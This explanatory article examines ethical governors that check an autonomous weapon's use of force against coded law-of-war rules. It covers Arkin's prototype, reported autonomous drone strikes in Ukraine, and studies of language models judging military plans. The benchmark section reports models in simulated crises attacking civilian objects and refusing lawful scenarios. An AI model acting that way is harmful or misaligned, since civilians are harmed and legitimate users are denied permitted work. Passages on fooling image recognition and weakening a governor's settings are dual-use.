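# Ethical governors for military robots: building legal rules into machines, and what this does to the soldiers beside them

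## What an ethical governor is and which rules it must enforce

An ethical governor is a software component that checks a machine's proposed use of force against coded rules, then allows, changes or blocks it. Suppose an armed unmanned aircraft is patrolling a valley under orders to destroy enemy missile launchers. Its targeting software recognises a launcher parked against the wall of a village clinic and issues a command to fire. The command goes first to the governor, which compares the missile's expected blast with a list of protected sites, finds that the blast would reach the clinic, and blocks the shot. The targeting software correctly identified a launcher covered by its orders, but it does not contain the rule that protects the clinic.

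The main design idea is to keep the check separate from the targeting. The roboticist Ronald Arkin set out the scheme in a 2009 book. Park's review of the book, *Ronald C. Arkin*, describes the governor as a reviewer that acts after the robot has selected a behaviour and before the robot carries it out. In principle, engineers can then write and test the rules without rebuilding the software that finds targets. Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the first prototype between 2006 and 2009.

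### The rules

The aircraft in the valley is an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* cites the International Committee of the Red Cross, which points out that whoever launches such a weapon neither picks the particular object it will hit nor knows in advance what that object will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. A drone sent to a stretch of road to find and hit tanks is therefore autonomous. If a pilot marks one tank on a screen and software steers only the last few seconds, the drone is not autonomous, though it may have the same airframe, camera and computer. Arkin uses a similar definition in a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, and adds that a commander must still give the machine its mission,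 as with a soldier.

Such a weapon must follow two sets of rules. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that limit the use of force in armed conflict. It applies to both invaders and defenders, so neither may shoot a soldier who has surrendered. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law but cannot allow what it forbids. For example, a headquarters may forbid every air strike within 500 metres of a village, including strikes that the law would allow.

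Within the law of war, four principles do most of the work in targeting.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. A gunner may fire at the launcher's crew but not at the farmer watching from the next field. If the farmer starts directing the crew's fire by radio, he loses his protection as a civilian for as long as he takes a direct part in the fighting. Lawyers disagree about when such participation begins and ends. In a comment printed with Park's review, the law scholar Sarah Knuckey cites these disputes as a reason lawyers may find Arkin's hopes of programming the law too optimistic.

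Military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and it never excuses what another rule forbids. For example, it permits destroying an enemy launcher but not burning the village the launcher drove through.

Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Destroying one launcher might justify breaking the clinic's windows, but hardly killing a ward full of patients. The law judges the attacker on what was foreseeable before the attack, not on how many people died.

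Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target, choosing a smaller weapon or a better moment, and calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. Waiting until the launcher has driven clear of the clinic is a precaution. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that verification is hardest when jamming cuts a drone's radio link, because nobody can then establish what the drone saw or targeted, even after the strike.

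A governor stores these rules in machine-readable form, as constraints. Prohibitions specify when the weapon must not fire, and obligations specify when it must. In the design that Arkin summarises for UNODA, the weapon may fire only if no prohibition forbids it and a human commander has obligated it to. The weapon therefore holds fire by default, even against a target that no prohibition protects.

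### The steam engine and the artificial conscience

Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor for the steam engine, which had two heavy balls hung from a spinning shaft that the engine drove. When the engine ran too fast, the balls swung outwards and a linkage closed the steam valve a little. When the engine slowed, the balls dropped and the valve opened again. The governor only kept the engine within limits set by its builder, without anyone operating the valve. Arkin wanted a robot's use of force to be limited in the same way, though critics have doubted that a legal judgement resembles the speed of a shaft.

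Park dates the research to 2006, under a contract with the US Department of Defense, and gives its aim as an "artificial conscience" for military robots. The governor was one of four components. Ethical behavioural control acts before the governor does, shaping the robot's options so that it can select only permissible actions. An ethical adaptor reviews actions afterwards and updates the constraints, and a responsibility advisor makes it possible to attribute an unethical act to a human being. Arkin also set out four steps for any attack, in order: confirm that specific people have accepted responsibility, establish military necessity, maximise discrimination between combatants and noncombatants, and use the minimum force required.

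In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin explains that he built this system because he is convinced that robots can behave better in battle than human soldiers do. He does not expect them to behave perfectly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when identification is uncertain, and a commander can sacrifice it. It can operate without fear or anger. It also need not fall into what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the habit under stress of reading new information to fit what one already believes, which investigators think contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and to combine reports from many sources faster than people can. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could watch everyone's conduct and report violations, and that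 its presence alone might reduce them.

Most of these are predictions about engineering. The absence of fear, however, follows from what a robot is, and it is the strongest part of the case. But a machine that does not panic can still mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle. Arkin accepts this and lists better-than-human target discrimination among the "daunting problems remaining".

### What soldiers in Iraq told the Army

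For evidence on the human side Arkin relied chiefly on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's Office, known as MHAT IV after the Mental Health Advisory Team that produced it. The team surveyed soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq about their mental health and, unusually, about battlefield ethics. These are results that Arkin takes from the report:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
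| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a unit member for needless damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that their leaders had made it clear not to mistreat noncombatants | over a quarter | a third |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

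Across both groups, about 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by unnecessarily damaging or destroying Iraqi property or by unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to obtain important information. Just under 10% reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission. Respondents with high anger, heavy combat exposure or a positive screen for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants.

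The link with anger supports Arkin's case. If angry troops mistreat civilians about twice as often as calm ones, a combatant that cannot be angry removes one source of abuse. But this is a correlation, and the survey also linked violations to heavy combat and to losing a team member, so those experiences may explain part of it. The answers are also self-reported, and some people will have kept quiet about what they did. "Did not agree" can include the undecided as well as those who would actively shield a comrade.

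The larger difficulty is that a governor checks only the release of weapons, while the mistreatment in the survey's 10% figure consists of kicks, blows and wrecked property. Arkin's summary gives no rate of unlawful shootings per engagement to compare with a machine's error rate, and the survey did not cover machines. MHAT IV therefore gives a reason to doubt that human conduct is a high bar, but it cannot show that any robot meets it.

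Arkin's other evidence has a similar limit. He cites a sociological study of Vietnam in which all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the killing of noncombatants. These figures count witnesses together with perpetrators. His explanations for war crimes also include causes other than emotion, such as poor training, rapid turnover of commanders and unclear orders, which stay unclear when someone encodes them for a robot.

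### Where things stand in late 2026

Weapons that pick their own targets have reached the battlefield, if the reports from Ukraine are right. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian fixed-wing drone, flying with about five others, crashed into the wall of a block of flats in the city of Zaporizhzhia before reaching its target. Three civilians died when the blast caught people sheltering nearby. None of the drones was transmitting radio signals. Hindustan Times, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line and that onboard software chose what to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

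The physical evidence for this case is fairly strong. Investigators found video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and two of the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a cheap minicomputer made by Nvidia. Its data was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified which classes of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of module from photographs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Still, the account of the wreckage comes largely from the Ukrainian side. The news reports, including The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, also rely on the same New York Times investigation, so having several of them adds little confirmation.

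The evidence for an earlier claim is much weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told journalists in 2026 that about two years earlier, near Bakhmut, ten quadcopters had flown to a section of the front and attacked whatever their software recognised there, with no video link to an operator. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, no recording of the attack exists, and the evidence for several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck comes from piloted drones that inspected the area later. Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* notes that Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two dead and qualifies the whole story with "if true", which seems appropriate. Kokhanovskyy says wider use never followed, because Ukraine's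 defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final phase of an attack.

A governor that checked only the aim point probably would not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia, because they died when the drone failed to clear a building on its approach. The governor would have needed a rule that accounted for possible misses and for the people living under the flight path. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the drone had a governor. Investigators describe code that specified what to attack, and the reports mention no separate check of the attack against the law.

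It is harder to establish whether any fielded weapon carries a governor in Arkin's sense, since armies and manufacturers rarely publish their fire-control software. In his 2017 chapter for UNODA, Arkin estimated that ethical autonomy was still in the early stages of basic research and that its use in battle was likely "a decade or two away". According to Park, Arkin's 2009 book had estimated that robots able to engage targets unsupervised beside human soldiers were twenty to thirty years away. The Ukrainian drones are crude compared with what he had in mind, but they suggest that unsupervised attack has arrived sooner than he expected, and possibly before the governors meant to restrain it. No treaty yet requires a governor. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Geneva talks of November 2026 ended with a two-year process to develop an instrument,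 but no mandate to negotiate a binding one. For now, a force that wants a governor must specify it from existing law and its own orders.

### What the work involves

For the launcher beside the clinic, lawyers and engineers have to write the rules long before the aircraft takes off. The rules specify which sites the governor protects, how much expected harm is excessive for a target of this value, and which limits come from the law and which from a mission order that a commander may relax. Engineers then build the check, which has to run in the short time between the command to fire and the weapon's release.

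Testers have to try the governor on bad inputs as well as good ones, such as a map that omits a clinic or a sensor that misidentifies a truck as a launcher. Before the mission, the force has to settle who is responsible for the order, the rule set and any override, meaning a human decision to set aside the governor's output. The soldiers who will work beside the machine need to learn what the governor checks and what it leaves out, so that they don't assume a shot is lawful just because no coded rule stopped it.

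## Writing the law of war as constraints a machine can check

A governor needs a legal prohibition written as a statement that software can evaluate as true or false just before weapon release, whereas a lawyer can tell an aircrew not to bomb churches and rely on them to recognise one. In Arkin's prototype, each constraint was a record with seven fields. The right-hand column gives the entries for the ban on attacking cultural property.

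| Field | What it holds | Entry for cultural property |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | The body of rules behind the constraint | Laws of war |
| Active flag | Whether the governor applies it on this mission | Active |
| Short description | A label for the operator | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The legal rule in words | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
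| Classification | The principle behind it, such as discrimination or proportionality, for sorting | Not given |
| Logical form | The condition that triggers the constraint | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The type, the active flag and the logical form determine whether the weapon may fire. The origin and the two descriptions are there so that an operator can read which rule stopped the weapon from firing.

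### From a church to a formula

To turn the legal rule into the formula, the designers replaced "cultural property" with a set of landmarks stored in the machine. Someone had to choose these landmarks, and the prototype's set included a cemetery. The designers replaced "attack" with the target's nearness to a landmark, so this constraint depends on the target's location. A later step estimates what the weapon would damage. They also added "TargetDiscriminated", which is true when the perception software has classified the target with a certainty above a threshold set before the mission.

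When a lorry is identified as military and is parked beside a monastery, both conditions of the cultural-property prohibition are met, so the governor blocks the shot. Once the lorry has driven two kilometres down the road, the second condition is no longer met and the prohibition lapses. If the lorry is still at the monastery but the system cannot identify it as military, the first condition is not met, so the prohibition doesn't apply, even though the monastery is in just as much danger. The weapon still doesn't fire, because a separate test requires identification first. A lawyer who reviewed only the cultural-property record would not know about that test, so the constraints need to be reviewed as a set.

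The formula also doesn't define how close a target must be to a cultural landmark to count as near it. The code that produces "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark" sets that distance in metres, so a lawyer who has approved only the formula has not approved the distance.

The largest omission is military use. If the enemy puts an artillery observer in the monastery's tower, the building can lose its protection under strict treaty conditions. The prototype's formula has no term for military use, so it keeps blocking the attack. Engineers could add "AND NOT LandmarkInMilitaryUse", but a sensor or person would then have to establish that use. Hospitals are harder because the attacker must normally give a warning first and allow reasonable time for the hospital to comply. A constraint with that exception needs to track the warning, the deadline and the response. Each added exception is another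 condition that the software can wrongly find true, and in this case the error would remove protection from a working hospital.

Leaving the exception out makes the governor stricter than the law. This is the safer mistake for the people inside the building, but an enemy who knows about it can use the tower freely. Other omissions are dangerous because they make the governor more lenient than the law. For example, the formula doesn't protect a village shrine that is missing from the map, even though the law does.

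### Duty and permission

Deontic logic is the logic of duty and permission. It adds to ordinary true-or-false statements an operator O, for "it is obligatory that". "Forbidden to fire" then means O(not fire), and "permitted to fire" means that O(not fire) does not hold. Arkin's design allowed for constraints in deontic logic, but the prototype used propositional logic, which has only true and false statements joined by words such as AND and NOT, and left the duty to the type field. Write f₁ to fₙ for the logical forms of the active prohibitions and o₁ to oₘ for those of the active obligations. Before the check on proportionality, the condition for firing is:

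NOT (f₁ OR … OR fₙ) AND (o₁ OR … OR oₘ)

This formula for holding fire by default doesn't quite match the law. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe the law of war as a mixture of prohibitions, permissions and obligations, but the prototype records only prohibitions and obligations. The law generally permits killing an enemy soldier in battle but rarely requires it. Because the governor needs a positive reason to fire, that reason has to come from mission orders, such as the prototype's "Enemy convoys must be engaged". A soldier may lawfully let a convoy of exhausted conscripts pass, but a machine with that obligation can't choose to do so unless somebody writes an exception.

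Rules can also conflict, as when one requires a shot and another forbids it. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reports that an early attempt to build governors from formal logic ran into trouble with even simple contradictions, which made the machine's behavior hard to guarantee. Arkin's design avoids this problem by always giving prohibitions priority.

Propositional logic is also clumsy because it treats "the target is near a cultural landmark" as a single statement with no parts. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin said that much of his group's work used first-order predicate logic, which can refer to objects and their properties. An engineer can then write one prohibition covering every cultural landmark within d metres of the target. Arkin added that the logic need not be deep, because the matter is often so explicit.

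### Two memories and two keys

The prototype kept its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory held prohibitions from the law of war and from standing rules of engagement, which carry over from mission to mission. Short-term memory held the rules of engagement for the current mission, including any obligation to fire. Mission staff can therefore change the current mission's rules without changing the prohibitions in long-term memory. In Arkin's design, changing the law-of-war constraints requires "two-key permission", so no one can do it alone.

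The arrangement follows the legal hierarchy, in which mission orders may add to the law's restrictions but not relax them. As Arkin and colleagues explain, American forces write their rules of engagement together with military lawyers. The force still has to decide who holds the keys. A commander and a lawyer from outside the commander's staff would be a sensible pair, because two officers under the same pressure to hit the same target are hardly independent.

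A two-key lock on the text of the constraints is not enough. Switching a prohibition's active flag to "inactive" has the same effect as deleting it. Lowering the certainty threshold for "TargetDiscriminated" from 95% to 70% changes no constraint but lets the weapon fire at more doubtful targets. Somebody could also shrink the distance around a landmark or drop a landmark from the list. A force that wants the law to stay fixed has to lock all of these settings.

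### Rules that translate and standards that don't

Some legal duties require little more than checking facts. A no-strike list is a set of coordinates, and a mission boundary is a line on a map. One of the prototype's rules prohibited attacks on enemy units outside that boundary. If the position data is accurate and the map is up to date, software can apply these limits more consistently than a tired pilot.

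A rule protecting emblems is fairly simple to write as logic, since a red cross on a white ground has a fixed shape and meaning, but the machine has to recognize the emblem. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, discuss an experiment in which researchers added marks resembling wear to a stop sign, and image-recognition software read it as a 45 mph speed sign every time. A second team found that software made no such errors when it first located the sign in the scene. They argued that the first team had made the task artificial by cropping the pictures by hand. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick that works at every angle, at every distance and in all light, but that the question needs more research. Mud, smoke or a limp flag will probably cause more recognition errors than deliberate tampering.

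Lawyers call other duties standards, because applying them takes judgement about the particular case. The duty to spare people who surrender is a standard. A crew that jumps out of a burning vehicle may be giving up or running to the next gun, and the difference is what they intend. Armies could turn part of this standard into a rule by agreeing on a signal, such as the surrender beacons Galliott and Scholz mention, but that would help only people who have a beacon.

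Direct participation in hostilities is even harder to write as a constraint, because lawyers dispute where it begins and ends. A constraint meant to identify a farmer who is directing fire by radio might read "uses a radio near an enemy battery", but that would also cover a shepherd phoning home. Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that machines will not separate fighters from civilians reliably enough. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that this argument treats reliability as a simple measure. The objection is fair, since the same software may do well against tanks in a desert and badly in a market, but it doesn't provide a usable constraint for the market.

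Excessive harm may be the hardest to write as a constraint, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The prototype used a table of hypothetical values that paired levels of military necessity with levels of damage. Nallur concludes that no known governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportional.

Rules can also fail to cover situations that nobody foresaw. Arkin's 2009 book, quoted by Briggs (2010) in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, requires constraints that span "the space of all possible discernible situations". Nallur notes that the designers of a rule-based system must choose its rules in advance, while an autonomous machine will meet cases they never considered. Formal constraints can give mathematical certainty that the machine will never enter a forbidden state. But that certainty applies only to states as the software describes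 them, so it fails if, for example, the software's map omits a clinic.

### What no program can decide

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) make the more radical objection that some choices have a right answer that no computer can always find. They rely on the halting problem, which shows that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop.

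Suppose a checker could always determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We could then build a second program that takes any program's code and uses the checker to find out whether that program stops when run on its own code. If the checker returns yes, the second program loops forever; if it returns no, the second program stops. So when the second program runs on its own code, it does the opposite of the checker's result. The checker is therefore wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

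Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral choice. An engineer suspected of sabotage delivers software for a railway switch and its source code. A robot guard must release her if the software can never send a train into the workers on the line, and detain her if it can. The robot has all the information and one choice is right, but no program can choose correctly in every case.

Even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly, no program can always tell whether it is dangerous. For any program B, she could write switch software that runs B for as many steps as its own input is long, then sends the train towards the workers if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, but it is dangerous exactly when B eventually stops, and no program can always determine whether B will stop. In a military version of the problem, drones land on vehicles whose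 autopilots terrorists may have altered, inspect the code, and must use deadly force if and only if it is malicious.

The paper concedes that such cases may be rare and contrived. A more useful reply is that a governor doesn't have to find the right answer every time if it blocks any shot it hasn't established to be lawful within, say, half a second. It will then block some lawful shots, but the halting problem will never cause it to permit an unlawful one. The prototype's own constraints don't raise the problem, because evaluating a finite formula over a finite list of true and false statements always ends. The problem arises when a machine has to predict what other software will do.

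The reply that a machine can refuse to fire when unsure works only where holding fire is the safe option. In the vehicle example, a drone that holds fire may allow a hijacked convoy to cause a crash that kills hundreds. The machine must also be able to detect when it is unsure. If its perception software labels an ambulance a troop carrier with 99% certainty, the governor has no reason to refuse. Such confident errors are a far more likely cause of wrongful shots than undecidable mathematics.

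### The whole law or a short list

Given these limits, designers have to choose how much of the law to encode. Galliott and Scholz describe Arkin's governor as the most advanced prototype of a "maximally-just" system, one that reasons about everything the law and the orders permit, forbid and require. They argue for a "minimally-just" alternative, in which a person selects the target and the weapon carries a short, hard-coded list of things it must not hit, such as protected emblems, protected sites and people signalling surrender. If one of these unexpectedly appears in the target area, the weapon aborts the strike.

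Galliott and Scholz argue that every piece of legal interpretation in software is another place for a fatal mistake, above all where interests conflict. A device that can only block attacks cannot start an unlawful one. It could also be built into ordinary guided missiles, where it might save people now, while the maximal governor is still a research project. They accept that a maximal system has one advantage over theirs, which is that it could carry out a morally required attack its engineers had not foreseen.

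The obvious objection is that fighters will paint red crosses on their ammunition trucks. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is already a war crime, that investigators can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon reacts only to protected objects the planners did not expect. If the planners know that a cross is false, they can record that before launch. This answer is convincing for buildings, which stay in place while somebody checks, but less so for a newly marked truck, which may move before anyone can check it.

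Because the constraint covers only the "unexpected", the weapon will not correct planners who knew about a hospital and wrongly judged the strike lawful. Most civilians also carry no emblem. Galliott and Scholz suggest that such weapons might prevent disasters like the one in which a guided bomb hit a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing. But a list of emblems, protected sites and surrender signals would not have stopped that bomb unless it also included trains.

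A more serious problem is that the minimal design depends on a human having already judged distinction and proportionality for the specific target. Someone has done this for a guided missile, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, so if the governor only checks a short list of prohibitions, no one makes the hardest judgements. The minimal governor therefore seems a good addition to weapons that people aim, but a poor justification for using weapons that select their own targets.

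### Language models as readers of the law

A language model trained on legal texts might avoid the translation problem, because it could account for the observer in the monastery tower without anyone coding the exception. Recent studies give some idea of how well this works. They tested models on exams, planning and judging written plans, but none placed a model between targeting software and a weapon.

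*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, many of them small or older, on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ran from 81.1% to 95.4%, where guessing among three options would give about 33%. Even the stronger models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. The questions mostly test recall, however. One describes a strike expected to kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions, so a model can choose it without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive.

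Models do worse when they have to choose actions than when they answer exam questions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports on 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions over several turns. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%, and they tolerated more civilian harm as the crises went on. GPT-4o had shared the top score in the exam set by Johns and colleagues.

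Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, and measured how often their plans complied with the law where a legal constraint applied:

| Models | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% to 92.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

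The small models matter most for a weapon that has lost its radio link, because it must rely on its onboard computer. They took roughly half a minute per decision, against the study's limit of five seconds. Compressing one of them to save memory cut its compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%. Failing to identify that a constraint applied was correlated with breaking it. Asking models to reason before deciding raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

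The most relevant part of the study is a small trial of models as judges, because a governor also judges someone else's plan. Five models assessed 27 plans that human experts had also judged. The models agreed with the experts 88.9% of the time when given a checklist written by military lawyers, and 71.1% of the time without it. The published error rates imply that 14 of the 27 plans were unlawful. If so, the five models gave 70 verdicts on unlawful plans in each condition, and wrongly approved the plan in 11 of them with the checklist and 26 without it. Even with the checklist, that is about one in six, which is far too many for a device meant to stop unlawful attacks, though 27 plans can give only a rough estimate.

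Another weakness of the study is that three of the models it tested also judged the main results. It also dates its tests to January and February 2026, although GPT-5.4 came out in March. If its results are roughly right, however, language models do not remove the need to translate the law, since they did best when lawyers had already broken the law down into items to check.

A commercial model also comes with limits that no military lawyer wrote. Li and colleagues found that all three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused equally violent scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia. Johns and colleagues found that words such as "engage" seemed to trigger refusals in some models, even in questions about lawful conduct. Companies can also change these limits. Drinkall reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta have all removed bans on military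 use from their policies. A force that built a governor on such a model would be subject to the company's choices, and an update could change how the governor behaves unless the force froze the version it had approved.

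## Checking a proposed shot, step by step

Arkin's group built its prototype in MissionLab, a program for planning and simulating robot missions, and tried it on a simulated unmanned aircraft. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe the governor as a "bolt-on component". It sits between the software that proposes the aircraft's actions (the controller) and the hardware that carries them out.

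The check begins only if the aircraft has authority to use lethal force, the attack has some military necessity, and a person has accepted responsibility. The governor then applies four tests in order and blocks the shot if it fails any of them. The identification of the target must be certain enough, no prohibition may apply, at least one obligation must apply, and some way of attacking must keep the expected harm within a set limit.

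### Identifying the target

The perception software assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ (lambda). Before the mission, staff set a threshold τ (tau) for each class. If τ for combatants is 0.95, a man classified as a combatant with λ = 0.97 passes the test, but a man with λ = 0.90 does not. The aircraft may not fire at the second man, but the design allows for tactics that raise the certainty, such as flying round for a better view. It also lets the governor update the identification with reports from the Global Information Grid, a US military network for sharing information, though the 2009 report leaves the method for later work.

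The later tests all depend on this classification, which the prototype took as given. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner concede in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that identifying targets accurately enough is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Image recognition has improved greatly since they wrote, but a camera still can't show which of two men in civilian clothes belongs to an armed group.

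Next, an evidence generator turns the sensor readings, the map and the mission's boundaries into short statements, such as "the target is within a kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts them on a shared list, which the designers call a blackboard, and recomputes the list every time the controller proposes an action. If a convoy has driven away from a clinic since the last proposal, the generator removes the statement about the clinic. The constraints can only use statements on this list, so they can't protect people carrying a stretcher if the generator has no statement for that.

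### Prohibitions first, then obligations

The governor collects the active constraints from both of its memories, and a logic interpreter compares them with the blackboard. The shot fails the check if any prohibition is true, however valuable the target. If no prohibition is true, one true obligation is enough for the shot to pass.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) explains why the design requires an obligation to fire when the law requires only permission. With an obligation, somebody must write down beforehand what the weapon is to attack and where, which makes it easier to establish who is responsible for the shot. Before take-off, staff confirm each "kill box", an area in which the weapon may fire, and encode it as a constraint. They also list the candidate targets and classes of target in advance, and the aircraft must confirm a target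 again on the spot. The design does not let the system change its constraints by learning during a mission, so the rules the operator approved still apply when the aircraft fires.

When a test fails, the interpreter signals the "lethality permitter", the gateway between the controller and the weapons, which blocks the shot. The governor also reports which constraint stopped the shot, so that the planning software or a commander can choose another action. In the prototype, the aircraft resumed its mission.

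The published algorithm has a separate branch for a target who has surrendered or is wounded. The governor reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner. But the algorithm reaches this branch only after a prohibition has blocked the shot, so it works only if someone has coded a prohibition on attacking people who surrender and the perception software has recognised the surrender. Otherwise the governor still treats the surrendering soldier as an ordinary target.

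Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, objects that the governor is a bottleneck in combat where speed matters, and that its finite set of rules may block many lawful attacks. The objection about speed seems weak for the logical tests, since a computer can compare a few dozen statements very quickly. The objection about lawful attacks is stronger, because commanders will have a reason to switch constraints off if the map marks half a town as protected.

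### Choosing a weapon and a release point

A shot that passes the first three tests goes to the collateral damage estimator, which looks for the least harmful way to carry it out. The designers gave each weapon a set of figures, which they call hypothetical. These are the figures for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Combatant casualty radius | Non-combatant casualty radius | Structural damage radius |
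|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 (500 lb guided bomb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

A blast doesn't distinguish between soldiers and civilians, so the doubled radius for non-combatants is presumably a safety margin. The search works as follows:

1. Select the most effective weapon for the target and its surroundings.
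2. Go through every release point from which the weapon would neutralise the target, and discard those where the weapon's effects would violate a prohibition.
3. For each remaining point, estimate the "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly troops. Keep the point with the lowest figure.
4. If the carnage at that point is acceptable for a target of this importance, return the weapon and the point.
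5. If it is too high, or if every point violated a prohibition, repeat the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, suppress the shot.

For the fourth step, the designers set a limit on collateral damage at each level of military necessity, again with hypothetical values. They rated the damage as none, low, medium or high.

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
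|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Read literally, the algorithm stops at the first weapon that passes, so it minimises the harm that weapon causes but doesn't compare it with smaller weapons. At necessity 2, it will choose a bomb that causes low collateral damage even if a missile would cause none.

The main 2009 algorithm also omits a check. The line after the instruction to optimise proportionality is "Engage Target", although the text explains that a failed search suppresses the shot. A later version by Arkin and colleagues adds the check, so the aircraft fires only if it can achieve proportionality. An engineer who coded the earlier version line by line could have built a governor that fired after a failed search.

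### A funeral and a convoy

The designers demonstrated the governor in two simulated scenarios. In both, the aircraft carries four Hellfires and two GBU-12s and flies a set route over an area with two kill zones. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks. There are no known high-priority targets, so military necessity is 2. The controller proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, so the governor has some attacks to block.

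In the first scenario, which the designers based loosely on a real event, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The blackboard lists the target as an identified group of soldiers inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. Attacks near cultural landmarks are prohibited, so the governor suppresses the shot without evaluating which weapon to use, and reports the reason.

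The result is humane, but the governor reached it because the cemetery was in its set of landmarks, not because of the funeral. If the soldiers had held the service in an open field, that prohibition would not have applied, and the protection of any civilian mourners would have depended on the collateral damage estimate. The law doesn't protect soldiers merely because they are at a funeral, so in the cemetery the governor may well have been stricter than the law.

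In the second scenario, an enemy convoy is in the other kill zone, with a hospital to the west, a heavily populated block of flats to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy's position, but the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does, so the governor searches for a point from which to release the GBU-12 bomb. It rejects points that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition forbids this, and points that would damage the flats, because the target isn't important enough to justify it. No available release point removes all risk to civilians. The governor finds one from which the bomb would damage neither building and allows the attack, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

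Whether the taxi is an acceptable loss depends on where "low" damage ends and "medium" begins. The military necessity is relatively low, at 2, in the set-up, but moderate in the account of this scenario. The table allows only low damage at level 2, but also medium damage at level 3. A taxi may hold a driver alone or a family of five, and somebody has to decide before the mission whether five deaths count as low or medium damage.

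The algorithm checks weapons one at a time and stops at the first that passes, which in this scenario is the bomb. It therefore never compares the bomb with firing several Hellfires. A Hellfire has a non-combatant radius of 20 feet and might have spared the taxi, but it has only a 20% chance of neutralising the convoy. The aircraft carried four. If their chances were independent, firing all four would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), against 90% for the bomb. A commander might reasonably choose either option, depending on how much the convoy mattered.

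### A hospital 800 feet away

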